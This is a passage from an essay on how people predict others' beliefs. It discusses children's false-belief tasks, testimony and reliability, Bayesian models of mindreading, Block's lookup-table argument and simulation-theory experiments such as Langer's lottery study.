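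Inferences from everyday cues remain hard for much longer. In one story from *Strange Stories*, a test for older children, a nervous woman is walking home at night when a man comes up to ask her the time. She says, "Take my purse, just don't hurt me please!" The reader has to work out that she mistook him for a robber. *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* reports that school-aged children have difficulty with such stories, although they can certainly represent beliefs. It suggests that they may lack the knowledge of such situations needed to work out what is going on. Here they need to know how a stranger approaching in the dark would look to the woman, which they can't work out from the last-seen rule.

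These studies suggest that many children can predict mistakes like Maxi's well before they can reliably judge what someone else's evidence supports. That counts against the psychological claim that people need a general grasp of evidence to predict any false belief. But prediction may still require a more limited grasp. A four-year-old might see that Maxi has good reason to trust his memory and still be confused by a message about two red drawers. Most of the experiments also asked children who *knows* something, which may be harder to answer than what someone thinks.

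### What children expect people to believe when told

Children seem to understand testimony much earlier. In *Can an agent's false belief be corrected by an appropriate communication?*, Song, Onishi and colleagues (2008) showed 18-month-olds a woman hiding a ball in a box. While she was away, another woman moved it to a cup. When the first woman came back, the other told her either "The ball is in the cup!" or "I like the cup!". Infants looked longer when she reached for the box after the first sentence, and when she reached for the cup after the second. In a further experiment, the other woman only pointed to the ball's new place, and infants again seemed to expect this to correct the false belief.

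An infant might get this right just by noticing that the helpful sentence mentions both the ball and the cup. To rule this out, *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2019) compared "The ball is in the cup!" with "The ball and the cup!" in 60 Korean infants. After the full sentence, infants looked for an average of 24.9 seconds when the woman reached for the box and 13.5 seconds when she reached for the cup. After "The ball and the cup!", the averages were 15.0 seconds for the box and 21.0 seconds for the cup. The study confirms Song and colleagues' main result in another language, but Song worked on both studies, so it isn't an independent replication.

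Jin and colleagues conclude that infants don't ascribe beliefs by a rigid rule such as "seeing is believing". But the testimony rule is hardly less rigid, and it predicts the same results. The experiments also can't show that infants get the *content* of a belief from what someone says. The sentence was true in both studies, so an infant could have expected the woman, once informed, to go where the ball was. A more informative test would have the speaker say that the ball was in a third container, where it had never been. An infant following the testimony rule should then expect the woman to look there.

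Older children also consider how reliable a speaker is. Sobel and Corriveau (2010) summarise research suggesting that four-year-olds assume by default that adults are reliable, and that children discount information about words from less reliable adults. *Older but not younger preschoolers reject incorrect knowledge claims* reports that older preschoolers rejected a speaker's claim to know something when observable facts showed that it was incorrect, but younger ones did not.

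Deciding whom to believe is different from predicting whom someone else will believe. Suppose a child has heard that Tom is a liar, but Ines hasn't. The child should distrust Tom and still predict that Ines will believe him. If the child considers only Tom's reliability, she will wrongly predict that Ines will doubt him too. Experiments on whom children trust show that they can use a speaker's record, but not that they keep track of how much of that record another listener knows.

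It is also unclear what children understand about reliability. According to *Children Treat Grammatical Errors Differently for Native and Non-Native Speakers* (2022), five- and six-year-olds weigh speech errors differently depending on the speaker. This fits the idea that they reason about what the speaker knows rather than just associating errors with ignorance. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026) found that children credit people who give more information with more knowledge, but it leaves open how they do this. They might simply associate the two, or they might understand that detailed testimony is good evidence because someone who knew nothing about a subject could seldom say so much about it.

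### Adding a rule for each origin

A defender of tracking can respond to all these cases by adding rules. For example, people believe what they last saw unless someone has told them something else, and they believe what they are told unless that person has tricked them before. The defender can write a rule for each of the sledge stories, and another for each detail that changes what Ines thinks. The list would be long, but psychologists already use long lists. *Who Peeked?* (2024) reviews the cues from which children infer that someone knows something, including what the person has seen or heard, whether she has been right before, whether she had help, her cultural group and her relationships. It adds two more cues from a task about picking gumballs.

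A long list is not a problem in itself, since people remember the spellings of thousands of words. It is harder to say what happens when the rules disagree. Ines remembers leaving her sledge by the back door and her grandmother says that it is in the garage, but she also finds a note from her father, who meant to put it in the shed and then found the shed full. If each of $n$ sources can count for a place, count against it or be absent, the number of possible combinations is

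$$3^n$$

With six sources, there are 729 combinations. A tracker could store a separate answer for each one, but it would need to store less if it represented how much weight each source has for Ines and then combined the weights, as in calculating a belief from evidence. This is like the earlier argument that one shared state can replace many separate links between causes and actions, except that here the sources are alike in that each supports or undermines a belief.

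Friedman and colleagues' suggestion about noticeable features means that a child could also settle conflicts between sources by choosing the more noticeable one, without considering the evidence. One could test whether a child does this or weighs the evidence by making the worse source more noticeable. For example, Tom might shout that the sledge is in the garage, while Ines quietly reads a note from her father saying it is in the shed. If Ines knows that Tom likes to trick her, a child who considers her evidence should predict that she will look in the shed, while a child who goes by what stands out should predict the garage. The sledge is actually somewhere else, so a child can't get the right answer by ignoring Ines's beliefs.

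A list of exceptions also leaves out what they have in common. A pair of glasses on a table, a brother's past tricks and undisturbed snow are superficially different, but each matters because it suggests to Ines that she could have heard the same claim, or seen the same track, even if the sledge had been somewhere else. A predictor that represents this can handle exceptions it has never met. Suppose Ines hears a recorded message from her father about where he has put the sledge, then realises he recorded it last winter. Someone who understands why the glasses mattered can see that the date matters too, but a tracker that relies on a list needs a new entry.

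Inference creates a further difficulty for the list. One could add the rule that people believe what follows from their other beliefs, but a predictor using this rule must work out what follows. If it works through Ines's premises to the conclusion that the sledge is in the shed, it has modelled her reasoning. It could instead store familiar premises with the conclusions people usually draw from them, but it would then fail on unfamiliar combinations of premises. Dennett holds that to ascribe sophisticated beliefs, we have to trace a line of mainly good reasoning from beliefs we have already ascribed. The general rule also predicts too many beliefs, because people overlook many consequences of what they believe. To correct this, the predictor must consider which steps Ines is likely to take.

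Sometimes a predictor also has to withdraw a belief it has already ascribed. Király, Oláh and Kovács (2023) argue in *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* that infants can do this. A woman put two unfamiliar objects into two boxes and left, and someone else swapped them. Some infants then went next door and found her watching the room through a one-way mirror, while others found her reading beside a covered mirror. When she came back, she pointed to one box and asked for the "sefo", a made-up name. If she hadn't seen the swap, she presumably meant the object now in the other box. Of the 17 infants who had found her reading, 15 chose the other box, while 13 of the 15 who had found her at the mirror chose the box she was pointing to.

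Király and colleagues infer that infants store some information about where an ascribed belief came from, such as that the woman didn't see the swap, and discard the belief if this information turns out to be wrong. A simpler possibility is that infants who found her at the mirror no longer knew what she believed and just followed her pointing. Király and colleagues reply that even these infants must have realised that they should drop the belief they had ascribed. This is reasonable, but researchers dispute how well earlier results with the pointing task replicate. The infants also only needed to remember what the woman had access to, not to judge how well it supported her belief.

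The length of the list therefore doesn't determine whether it is a model of evidence. Ten thousand rules, each tied to its own kind of event, would still be tracking. A much shorter procedure would be a model of evidence if it represented how strongly the things Ines has seen and heard support a claim, used this to settle conflicts between sources, and adjusted it when she learned something new about a source. A predictor that does this is no longer *only* tracking. Defenders of tracking might object that it has just learned another regularity, but how a predictor acquired a representation doesn't determine what it represents. The predictor could still fall short of what some reasons-based accounts require, because it might predict how confident the evidence will make Ines without representing that she *ought* to be confident.

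Whether anyone needs such a model in practice depends partly on where false beliefs usually come from. If most everyday mistakes came from missed changes and honest testimony, two short rules would predict most of them. Someone who plants evidence needs more than these rules, because he has to find something that will produce a false belief the other person doesn't yet hold. With only the last-seen rule, Tom could think only of moving the sledge while Ines is out. To think of faking a track, he has to know what she would conclude from one. He also has to notice the snow against the shed door and clear it away before she gets home, or the track won't be convincing.

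## Calculating another's belief from their evidence

Before Tom fakes a track in the snow, he might wonder how sure it will make Ines that her sledge is in the shed. Bayesian models of mindreading offer a way to calculate this. In these models, an observer represents what another person believed beforehand, what that person then observed, and how she changes her mind in response to observations. The observer uses these to compute what the other person believes now. The models are a quantitative version of the reasons-based account, because the result depends on how strongly the person's observations support the claim.

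### One track, two beliefs

Suppose that Ines and her friend Leo both look out of the window and see a track leading to the shed. Let $H$ be the claim that the sledge is in the shed and $E$ the appearance of the track. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone should assign to $H$ after seeing $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

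Before looking out, both think the sledge is as likely as not to be in the shed, so $P(H)$ is 0.5. They also agree that, if nobody is playing tricks, such a track would appear with probability 0.9 if the sledge were in the shed and 0.1 if it were somewhere else. Ines doesn't suspect a trick, so she reaches

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

Leo knows what Tom is like. He thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Tom planted the track, and in that case it would be there wherever the sledge was. For Leo, the probability of seeing the track is therefore $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$ if the sledge is in the shed, and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$ if it isn't. He reaches

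$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 0.5} \approx 0.63$$

Ines and Leo have the same access, since they saw the same track through the same window, but the track gives Leo much weaker evidence. An observer who records only what each of them saw has to predict the same belief for both. Even if the observer knows that the sledge is in the cellar, the calculation doesn't use this fact, so the belief it predicts can be false.

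A standard false belief question wouldn't reveal the difference, because both children would try the shed first. But the difference would affect how much effort they would make to get in. Suppose digging out the shed door takes three quarters of the effort the sledge is worth to them. Then they should dig only if they think the probability that the sledge is inside is above 0.75, so Ines will dig and Leo won't.

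Children can apparently take account of such differences. In *Changing minds*, Magid, Yan and colleagues (2017) showed children aged four and a half to six a toy frog and two boxes. The Duck box held 45 rubber ducks and 15 balls, and the Ball box held 15 ducks and 45 balls. While the frog was away, the experimenter covered the boxes and either swapped them or left them in place. When the frog came back, he watched her take three ducks out of the Duck box, either by reaching in without looking or by peering in and picking them out. The children then had to say where the frog now thought the Duck box was.

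Three ducks drawn blindly are about 31 times as likely to come from the Duck box as from the Ball box. But someone looking for ducks can find three in either box, so ducks picked out on purpose don't show which box they came from, just as a planted track doesn't show where the sledge was. Among the children who had kept track of the boxes and of the frog's belief, 63% said that a blind draw of three ducks would lead him to think the boxes had changed places. The figure was 77% for a blind draw of five ducks and 13% for three ducks picked out on purpose. These children did better than earlier studies of inference might suggest, perhaps because they were asked what the frog thinks, not what he knows. Magid and colleagues also cite a 1993 study in which an experimenter reversed some evidence to trick a puppet, and four-year-olds expected the puppet to blame the wrong cause.

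Magid and colleagues compared a model of rational learning with five alternatives, including that children name the real location and that they expect the frog never to change his mind. The rational model fitted best. However, they didn't include a simple rule that gives the same answers: after a blind draw, people think the Duck box is where the ducks came from, and otherwise they think it is where they last saw it. When the boxes had stayed put, 97% of children said the frog would still think so after a blind draw, far more than the 63% who expected the same draw to change his mind. This suggests that children took his earlier belief into account, which counts against the rule. But the same difference would arise if some children followed the rule and others expected him never to change his mind. The rise from three ducks to five would suggest more directly that children weigh the evidence,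 but it was not statistically significant.

### The student and the food trucks

An observer can also infer what someone must have believed from what he does. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested a Bayesian model of this inference on adults. In their animations, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the near space. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far space, turns back and goes to the Korean one.

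Participants judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck, which never appears in the animation, was probably in the far space. They could have worked this out from his route. Walking takes effort, so he would not have passed the Korean truck unless he thought he had a fair chance of finding something better. He turned back when he saw the Lebanese truck, so he must have been hoping for the Mexican one.

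The model makes the same inference with probabilities. Let $S$ be the situation, $P$ what the student sees, $B_0$ and $B_1$ his beliefs before and after seeing it, $D$ his desires and $A$ his action. Then

$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

The last factor is the probability the observer gives each combination of situation, initial belief and desire before seeing the student move. $\Pr(P \mid S)$ depends on what is in his line of sight, and $\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)$ depends on how he updates his beliefs, which the model assumes he does by Bayes' rule. $\Pr(A \mid B_1, D)$ is the probability that he would act as he did, given what he then believes and wants. The model assumes that he usually takes the best available step, and Baker and colleagues chose how often he does so by fitting the model to participants' ratings. For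 the Maxi task, one would use the same assumptions in the other direction, from what Maxi saw to what he believes and then to where he looks.

In the first experiment, 16 participants rated the student's desires and his initial belief in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 participants had to infer the positions of three food carts from the agent's path. They couldn't see where the carts were, but they knew which food he preferred and that his two favourite carts might be closed. For example, if he looks at the cart in the north, goes to check the one in the west and then returns north, his favourite cart is probably in the west but closed, and his second choice is in the north.

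Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The true-belief model assumes the agent always knows where everything is, and the no-cost model assumes walking takes no effort. The motion-cue model leaves out beliefs and desires and predicts participants' ratings directly from features of the path, such as how far the agent moved towards each truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, on scenarios the researchers hadn't used to fit the model.

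| Model | Beliefs (trucks) | Desires (trucks) | Positions (carts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| True-belief | −0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| No-cost | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Motion-cue | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The true-belief model fails on beliefs because it can't represent someone as mistaken, which is also why most three-year-olds fail the Maxi task. The no-cost model does badly because a detour reveals little about a person who doesn't mind walking. But the motion-cue model, which is a weighted sum of path features, correlates with people's judgments about beliefs as well as the Bayesian model does. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions mostly fall into two clusters and so miss the finer differences between scenarios. The criticism is fair, but the study has no other ratings of beliefs on which to compare the models.

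The case for the Bayesian model therefore rests on its success across all three kinds of judgment. The motion-cue model needed ten fitted weights for the trucks and another 48 for the carts, and it still did worse on the carts. The Bayesian model used the same principles in both experiments. These results are evidence against a very simple tracker. Baker and colleagues suggest that a deep neural network might learn to approximate their model's inferences quickly, but they didn't test one.

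They also make claims only about which beliefs and desires people infer from which paths, not about how people infer them. Their program considers every combination of belief and desire at once, but they think people might settle on the desires first and then work out the beliefs.

### A language without "thinks"

A model of a student choosing between food trucks can't be applied to Ines and the track, so a researcher has to write a new one. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose that a theory of mind is like a programming language designed for one kind of job, and that models of particular situations are like different programs written in it. Their example is memo, a language cognitive scientists use to write models of mindreading. Its commands include "knows", "thinks", "wants" and "chooses".

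The language memo rules out some programs that make no psychological sense. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali, who has gone to a bar, but she doesn't know which one. If a programmer writes that she goes to whichever bar he is in, memo reports an error, because her choice would depend on something she doesn't know. In a general-purpose probabilistic programming language, a similar program runs and wrongly predicts that they will almost certainly meet.

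Chandra and colleagues use memo to describe the Smarties task. In this task, a child discovers that a sweet box contains a pencil and has to predict what a friend who hasn't looked inside will say is in it. The program first records that the box contains a pencil. It then records a second version of the box, containing sweets, inside the friend's "thinks" command. The friend's guess depends on this second version, so the program predicts that she will say "sweets".

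They then describe a smaller language, memo-junior, which lacks both "thinks" and "observes" (the command for updating a belief on new evidence). The only way to give the friend a belief about the box in memo-junior is to write that she "knows" what is in it, which refers to the single record of its contents. The program therefore predicts, as three-year-olds do, that she will say "pencil". Memo-junior can still represent what people want, so it can describe an experiment in which young children offered an adult the raw broccoli she liked, although they preferred crackers themselves.

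Chandra and colleagues assume, for the sake of the example, that three-year-olds fail because they can't represent false beliefs, so this comparison isn't evidence about those children. But it does identify what a predictor lacks if it can't represent false beliefs: a second record of the world that belongs to the other person and can differ from its own.

The second record doesn't have to include any evidence. In the Smarties program, the picture of sweets on the box appears only in a note for human readers, and the programmer enters the friend's belief by hand. A third language could therefore have "thinks" but not "observes". A program in that language could state the friend's false belief and predict her guess, but it would leave out her evidence for the belief. Someone would have to supply the belief, as the experimenter did when telling children that the puppet wrongly believed a coin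 was in a certain box. With "observes", a program can calculate the belief from what the friend has seen.

The calculation still needs numbers, and Chandra and colleagues try using a language model to supply them. In their example, Travis lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit Rachel, who studies at a University of California campus. The question is whether he thinks she is at Irvine, which is a fairly short drive away. The language model listed the campuses, estimated how worthwhile it would be to drive, take the train or fly to each, and wrote a memo program. The program calculated that he probably doesn't. This demonstration didn't test accuracy, but it shows how a Bayesian model could be applied to a situation its designers hadn't foreseen.

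### The witness and the document

Beliefs can match exactly and still have different futures. Suppose that a café burns down and two insurance assessors, Mira and Joe, want to know whether the fire started in the kitchen. It actually started in the wiring of the sign outside. Both begin at 0.5. Mira talks to a witness who says he saw flames in the kitchen, and Joe reads a report by a fire officer who inspected the building and blames the kitchen. Each of them thinks the evidence they have is nine times as likely if the fire did start there. It is easiest to calculate the result in odds:

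$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} = 1 \times 9 = 9$$

Odds of nine to one equal a probability of 0.9, so Mira and Joe now hold the same false belief with the same confidence. Then both learn that the witness was in another town that night and would have blamed the kitchen whatever had happened. His statement was just as likely if the fire had started elsewhere, so the 9 in Mira's calculation becomes a 1 and she returns to 0.5. Joe never relied on the witness, so he stays at 0.9.

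An observer who knew only that each of them was 90% sure would have to predict the same outcome for both. To predict both correctly, the observer needs to know what each belief is based on. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that Dennett's Boris got his news from *Pravda* can't predict what Boris will believe if *Pravda* withdraws the story.

A tracker could label each belief with its source, such as "from the witness", and drop the belief if the source turned out to be unreliable. Király and colleagues think infants do roughly this when they discard a belief they have ascribed. It works for Mira and Joe, but it isn't enough for a third assessor, Priya, who has both talked to the witness and read the report. If she treats the two sources as independent, her odds are $9 \times 9 = 81$, a probability of nearly 0.99. When she learns that the witness is unreliable, she should fall back to 0.9.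 To predict this, the observer has to know which sources she used and how much each contributed.

The observer may also have to ask where a source got its information. If Joe found out that the fire officer had only written down what the witness told her, his confidence should collapse too, and Priya would have counted a single story twice.

### Matching the predictions with a table

A defender of tracking can reply that all these answers would fit in a short table. One row would list 90% confidence for someone who sees the track and suspects nothing, another would list 63% for someone who thinks a trick is as likely as not, and others would cover the assessors before and after they learn about the witness. Looking up the answers would give the same predictions as calculating them.

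The philosopher Ned Block took this idea to its limit in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations lasting up to an hour. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a large enough team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types its next line. It always replies sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. The same method would work in principle for a test of any fixed length.

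Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows it to be unintelligent. Block's machine illustrates that no finite list of correct predictions can show that a predictor calculated them, which matters more for predicting beliefs than this dispute does.

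The table still has to come from somewhere. Block's programmers must think of every reply, and whoever fills in a table of beliefs must either work each one out or find out what people in that situation actually believe. A learned function avoids some of this work, because it can fill the gaps between the cases it has learned from. Suppose a tracker knows only that people reach 0.9 if they think there is no chance that the track was planted, and 0.63 if they think the chance is one half. It draws a straight line through these two points. If $q$ is the chance someone gives to planting, the Bayesian calculation gives

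$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.9 + 0.1q}{1 + q}$$

For someone who thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a trick, the line gives 0.79 and the calculation gives 0.77, a difference few experiments could detect. For someone who is certain that the track was planted, the line gives 0.37 and the calculation gives 0.5. The tracker would wrongly predict that she treats the track as evidence that the sledge is *not* in the shed, when the track should not change her belief.

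More examples would correct this mistake, and a sufficiently flexible function could match the calculation on any finite set of cases. The two can therefore give different predictions only on cases that the tracker's table or training didn't cover. One way to find such cases is to change one thing in the person's situation and see whether the prediction changes as it should. If Leo learns that Tom has been at his aunt's all day, someone who understands why Leo was suspicious will predict that Leo becomes as confident as Ines. A table would need a row for the aunt to give the same prediction, though one could be added after the experiment is published.

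Success on new cases doesn't prove that a learned function calculates the person's belief either. One would have to examine how the function reaches its answers to tell whether it represents the person's evidence, as with ToMnet, the network that learned to predict agents on a grid.

### What this means for the three readings

On the conceptual reading, memo adds to the case against the claim that ascribing a false belief requires representing its grounds, since a program can state the friend's belief about the sweet box without giving her any grounds for it. Block's argument gives the claim some support, because it suggests that a table might predict beliefs without ascribing them. But the table doesn't work anything out, so even if it fails to ascribe beliefs, it doesn't follow that it fails because it lacks a grasp of reasons.

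On the psychological reading of the question, there is reasonable evidence that people's judgments depend on the same things as the calculation, including what someone could see, what he believed before and how his evidence came about. But neither Baker's experiments nor Magid's show that people reach these judgments by calculating. It is especially hard to rule out that adults use simpler cues when these are good enough, because the Bayesian and motion-cue models matched people's judgments about beliefs equally well.

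On the practical reading, the answer depends on whether the prediction has to stay accurate as the person learns more. A predictor can work out where Ines will look this afternoon by using a table, or by calculating her belief once and discarding the calculation. But to follow Mira, Joe and Priya as they learn more about the witness, it has to keep some record of what each belief is based on and how strongly.

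Keeping such a record helps only if it is accurate and the person updates as the predictor expects. An observer who mistakenly thinks that Leo trusts Tom will do the arithmetic correctly but reach the wrong prediction, 0.9. Mira might also keep blaming the kitchen after the witness's story has been discredited, and an observer using Bayes' rule would then mispredict her belief even if every number in the calculation were correct.

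## Predicting beliefs that are held for bad reasons

If Mira goes on blaming the kitchen after she learns that the witness was in another town, her belief still has a cause, but she no longer has a good reason for it. Such beliefs are the hardest case for a reasons-based account. People often easily predict beliefs that come from bias, wishful thinking, habit or confusion, which they could not do if ascribing a false belief meant finding what makes it reasonable.

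Frank, for example, has sent his first novel to a publisher that usually telephones within a fortnight if it wants a book. After three months without a call, he thinks the editors must still be discussing it. His sister Helen considers the silence a bad sign, but she knew he would think this because she knows how much he wants the book to come out.

Helen can predict other mistakes too. Frank's office has moved its weekly meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday. He has read the announcement, but Helen still expects him to wake up next Tuesday thinking he has a meeting. He mixes up his colleagues Martin and Marvin, so when he hears that Marvin is engaged, she expects him to think that Martin is. Frank's manager believes that young people are careless, so if the photocopier breaks, Helen expects the manager to blame the trainee.

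A defender of the reasons-based account can reply that these people have reasons, just poor ones. The manager's conclusion follows fairly well from his prejudice, and Frank would mention the publisher's silence if asked why he was hopeful. But Helen still has to predict that Frank will take silence as a good sign. On Tuesday morning, he doesn't seem to have even a poor reason. Years of Tuesday meetings would have been a reason to expect another, but he has read the announcement that they have ended.

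### Using one's own mind as a model

Simulation theory offers a way to predict a badly reasoned belief without finding good reasons for it or knowing anything about bad reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the theory independently in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an early and influential defender. They were arguing against the "theory theory", whose central idea, according to Stich and Nichols in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, is that people predict and explain behaviour using a stored body of information, or misinformation, about how minds work.

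According to simulation theory, a predictor imagines having the other person's beliefs and desires and lets her own mind process them. She then ascribes the result to the other person instead of believing it or acting on it herself. Heal compares this to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel, where engineers measure how the model behaves and expect the real aircraft to behave similarly.

Nichols, Stich and colleagues (1996), in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, illustrate the difference between the two theories with Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just heard that Maria is Italian. According to the theory theory, we use what we know about how people draw inferences to predict that Sven will say yes if asked whether Maria likes pasta. According to simulation theory, we pretend to accept his premises, draw the conclusion ourselves, and attribute it to him. In simulating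 him, we use a rule of inference but don't need any beliefs about that rule.

Simulation is hard to classify as either a reasons-based or a tracking account. Unlike a tracker, someone who simulates Sven moves from his premises to his conclusion because the premises support it. But she thinks only about Maria and pasta, and doesn't need to represent Sven as having a reason for anything.

Simulation can also reproduce bad reasoning. Many people feel that a coin that has just landed heads five times is due to land tails. A predictor who shares this feeling will expect others to have it too, even if she has never heard of the gambler's fallacy. But she won't reproduce another person's random slip. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, point out that the obvious way to predict what someone will get for 123 + 456 + 789 is to do the sum. This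 gives 1,368, which is the wrong prediction if the other person forgets to carry.

Frank's case is harder, because Helen doesn't share his hopes. She can imagine wanting the book to come out, but an imagined wish may not distort her reasoning the way Frank's real wish distorts his. The experiments that Stich, Nichols and their colleagues used against simulation theory bear on whether imagined states have the same effects as real ones.

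### The lottery tickets

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, argue that in predictions based on simulation, "what you don't know won't hurt you". If our minds have a quirk we don't know about, a simulation should have the same quirk and so predict correctly, while a theory that omits the quirk should predict wrongly. They therefore looked for surprising quirks and asked whether people could predict them.

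Stich and Nichols's main example was an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who sold $1 tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. She let some buyers choose their ticket and assigned tickets to the others. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for more than four times as much on average as the others. Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students, who expected no significant difference.

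Goldman and the psychologist Paul Harris objected that the students could not properly imagine the buyers' situation. The students had heard about both groups, whereas each buyer knew about only one, and they had to imagine in a minute or two what had happened to the buyers over several days. Stich and Nichols accepted this and ran a better experiment with two colleagues. Thirty people judged whether 15 sentences were grammatical, and as a reward were either given a ticket for a $30 lottery or allowed to choose one. About five minutes later, the experimenter asked what they would sell it for. Another 77 people each watched a videotape of one person going through this procedure and predicted that person's price.

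| Average price | Received a ticket | Chose a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Langer's buyers | $1.96 | $8.67 |
| Participants in the new experiment | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| Observers' predictions | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| Observers' predictions, leaving out those above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Neither difference between the observers' predictions was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues argue that a simulation can go wrong only if the predictor's mind works differently from the other person's or the predictor imagines the wrong beliefs and desires. They think both are unlikely here, because the observers came from the same population as the participants and saw everything that happened.

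The result is weaker than it looks. When the highest guesses are excluded, the observers did expect a higher price from the man who had chosen his ticket, and a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. The man on the tape was also a confederate of the experimenters, so he had no real price of his own, and Nichols and colleagues could only compare the observers' guesses with the prices other people had set.

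The effect may also be fragile. Kühberger, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Choice or No Choice*, tried to reproduce the difference between choosing and receiving a ticket in four experiments and failed each time. They concluded that the effect depends on an unknown combination of factors, which makes it a poor test of anyone's ability to predict it. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that this doesn't matter, because their participants had shown the effect and the tape contained whatever had caused it, so a simulation should have reproduced it. They also suggested that Americans and Austrians may respond differently. But the four failed replications make it more likely that the difference between Nichols and colleagues' two groups of 15 arose by chance, in which case there was nothing for the observers to predict.

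Nichols and his colleagues had better evidence from an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler. Students looked at a mug with their university's logo on it, imagined owning it, and said how much money they would want in exchange. They then received one and could exchange it for money. In one group, the students had predicted an average of $3.73 but wanted $5.40. Students who hadn't made a prediction wanted $6.46. Each student who made a prediction was predicting herself, so the predictor and the person predicted had the same mind, and she only had to imagine owning an object in front of her.

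Nichols and his colleagues think that if simulation fails even in such a simple case, it is a mystery how it could explain our many successful predictions. A simulation theorist can reply that the failure is specific to feelings such as attachment, which imagining ownership doesn't produce. That reply protects simulation theory, but it also gives us reason to doubt that we can predict wishful thinking by imagining the wish.

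People can predict at least one such quirk. In another of Stich and Nichols's examples, shoppers who compared identical garments tended to prefer those on the right, though they denied that position had influenced them. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found this preference only when they arranged the objects in a particular way. They also found that people could predict it correctly if they had enough information to imagine the situation.

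All these experiments concern prices and choices, and the mistakes people make in predicting those may not extend to beliefs. Langer's name for her effect, the "illusion of control", suggests that buyers falsely believed choosing a ticket improved its chances. An experiment by Camille Wortman gives this some support. People who drew a marble from a can without looking felt more able to influence which colour they got than people for whom the experimenter drew it. But the observers of the lottery had to predict a price, so their mistakes don't show whether they could have predicted this belief.

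### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Another of Stich and Nichols's examples does concern beliefs. The psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues led people to think they were very good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and then explained that the evidence for this was phoney. Many participants still believed it. Observers who had watched both the deception and the explanation were even more likely to keep believing that the participant was good at the task.

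Stich and Nichols say that most people expect someone to drop a belief in this situation. As evidence, they mention a generation of psychologists who deceived participants and assumed that explaining the deception afterwards would undo its effects. This is suggestive, but they don't report an experiment in which people predicted what a participant would believe. The psychologists may also never have thought carefully about whether the explanation would work, in which case their mistake is little evidence of how people predict beliefs when they try to.

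The observers made the same mistake as the participants. Stich and Nichols note in their later paper that people often assume that others believe what they believe themselves. An observer who still thinks that the participant is good at the task could therefore correctly predict that the participant thinks so too. But because she shares the participant's bias, she would not regard the belief as groundless.

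The participants may also have had some reasons for their beliefs. Ross's group suggested that people think up explanations for their success and keep them after the original evidence is discredited. A participant might have decided that she was good at the task because she had often comforted unhappy friends. After learning that her score was fake, she would still remember comforting them. Someone who knew this could predict that her belief would persist, and would also know of a weak reason for it.

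### Heal's limit

Heal accepts that a predictor's ignorance of a quirk shouldn't matter if the simulation is set up correctly and runs smoothly. As Stich and Nichols report, she therefore concedes that their results are a problem for a simulation theory that covers every kind of decision. She replies by limiting the theory, claiming only that we can simulate a move from some thoughts to another that follows intelligibly from them. Sven's inference meets this condition. Having chosen a ticket doesn't make it intelligible to want several dollars more for it, so Heal doesn't expect anyone to predict this by simulation.

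There is a reason for the limit besides avoiding awkward results. Stich could find out how a drug will affect a friend's mood by taking it himself, but imagining taking it wouldn't help. The drug works chemically rather than by giving people something to think about, so imagining a dose doesn't reproduce its effect. Similarly, if owning a mug makes people value it more, but not through any train of thought they could follow, imagining owning it may leave out this effect.

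It is harder to say which links are intelligible. If Heal meant only rational links, simulation would work for Sven but not for people who think that tails is due, even though their reasoning is easy to follow in imagination. If "intelligible" just means that we can follow the link in imagination, the claim is close to the tautology that we can simulate whatever we can simulate. Wishful thinking doesn't fit neatly under either reading. We understand why Frank would like the silence to be a good sign, but wanting it to be one doesn't make it one.

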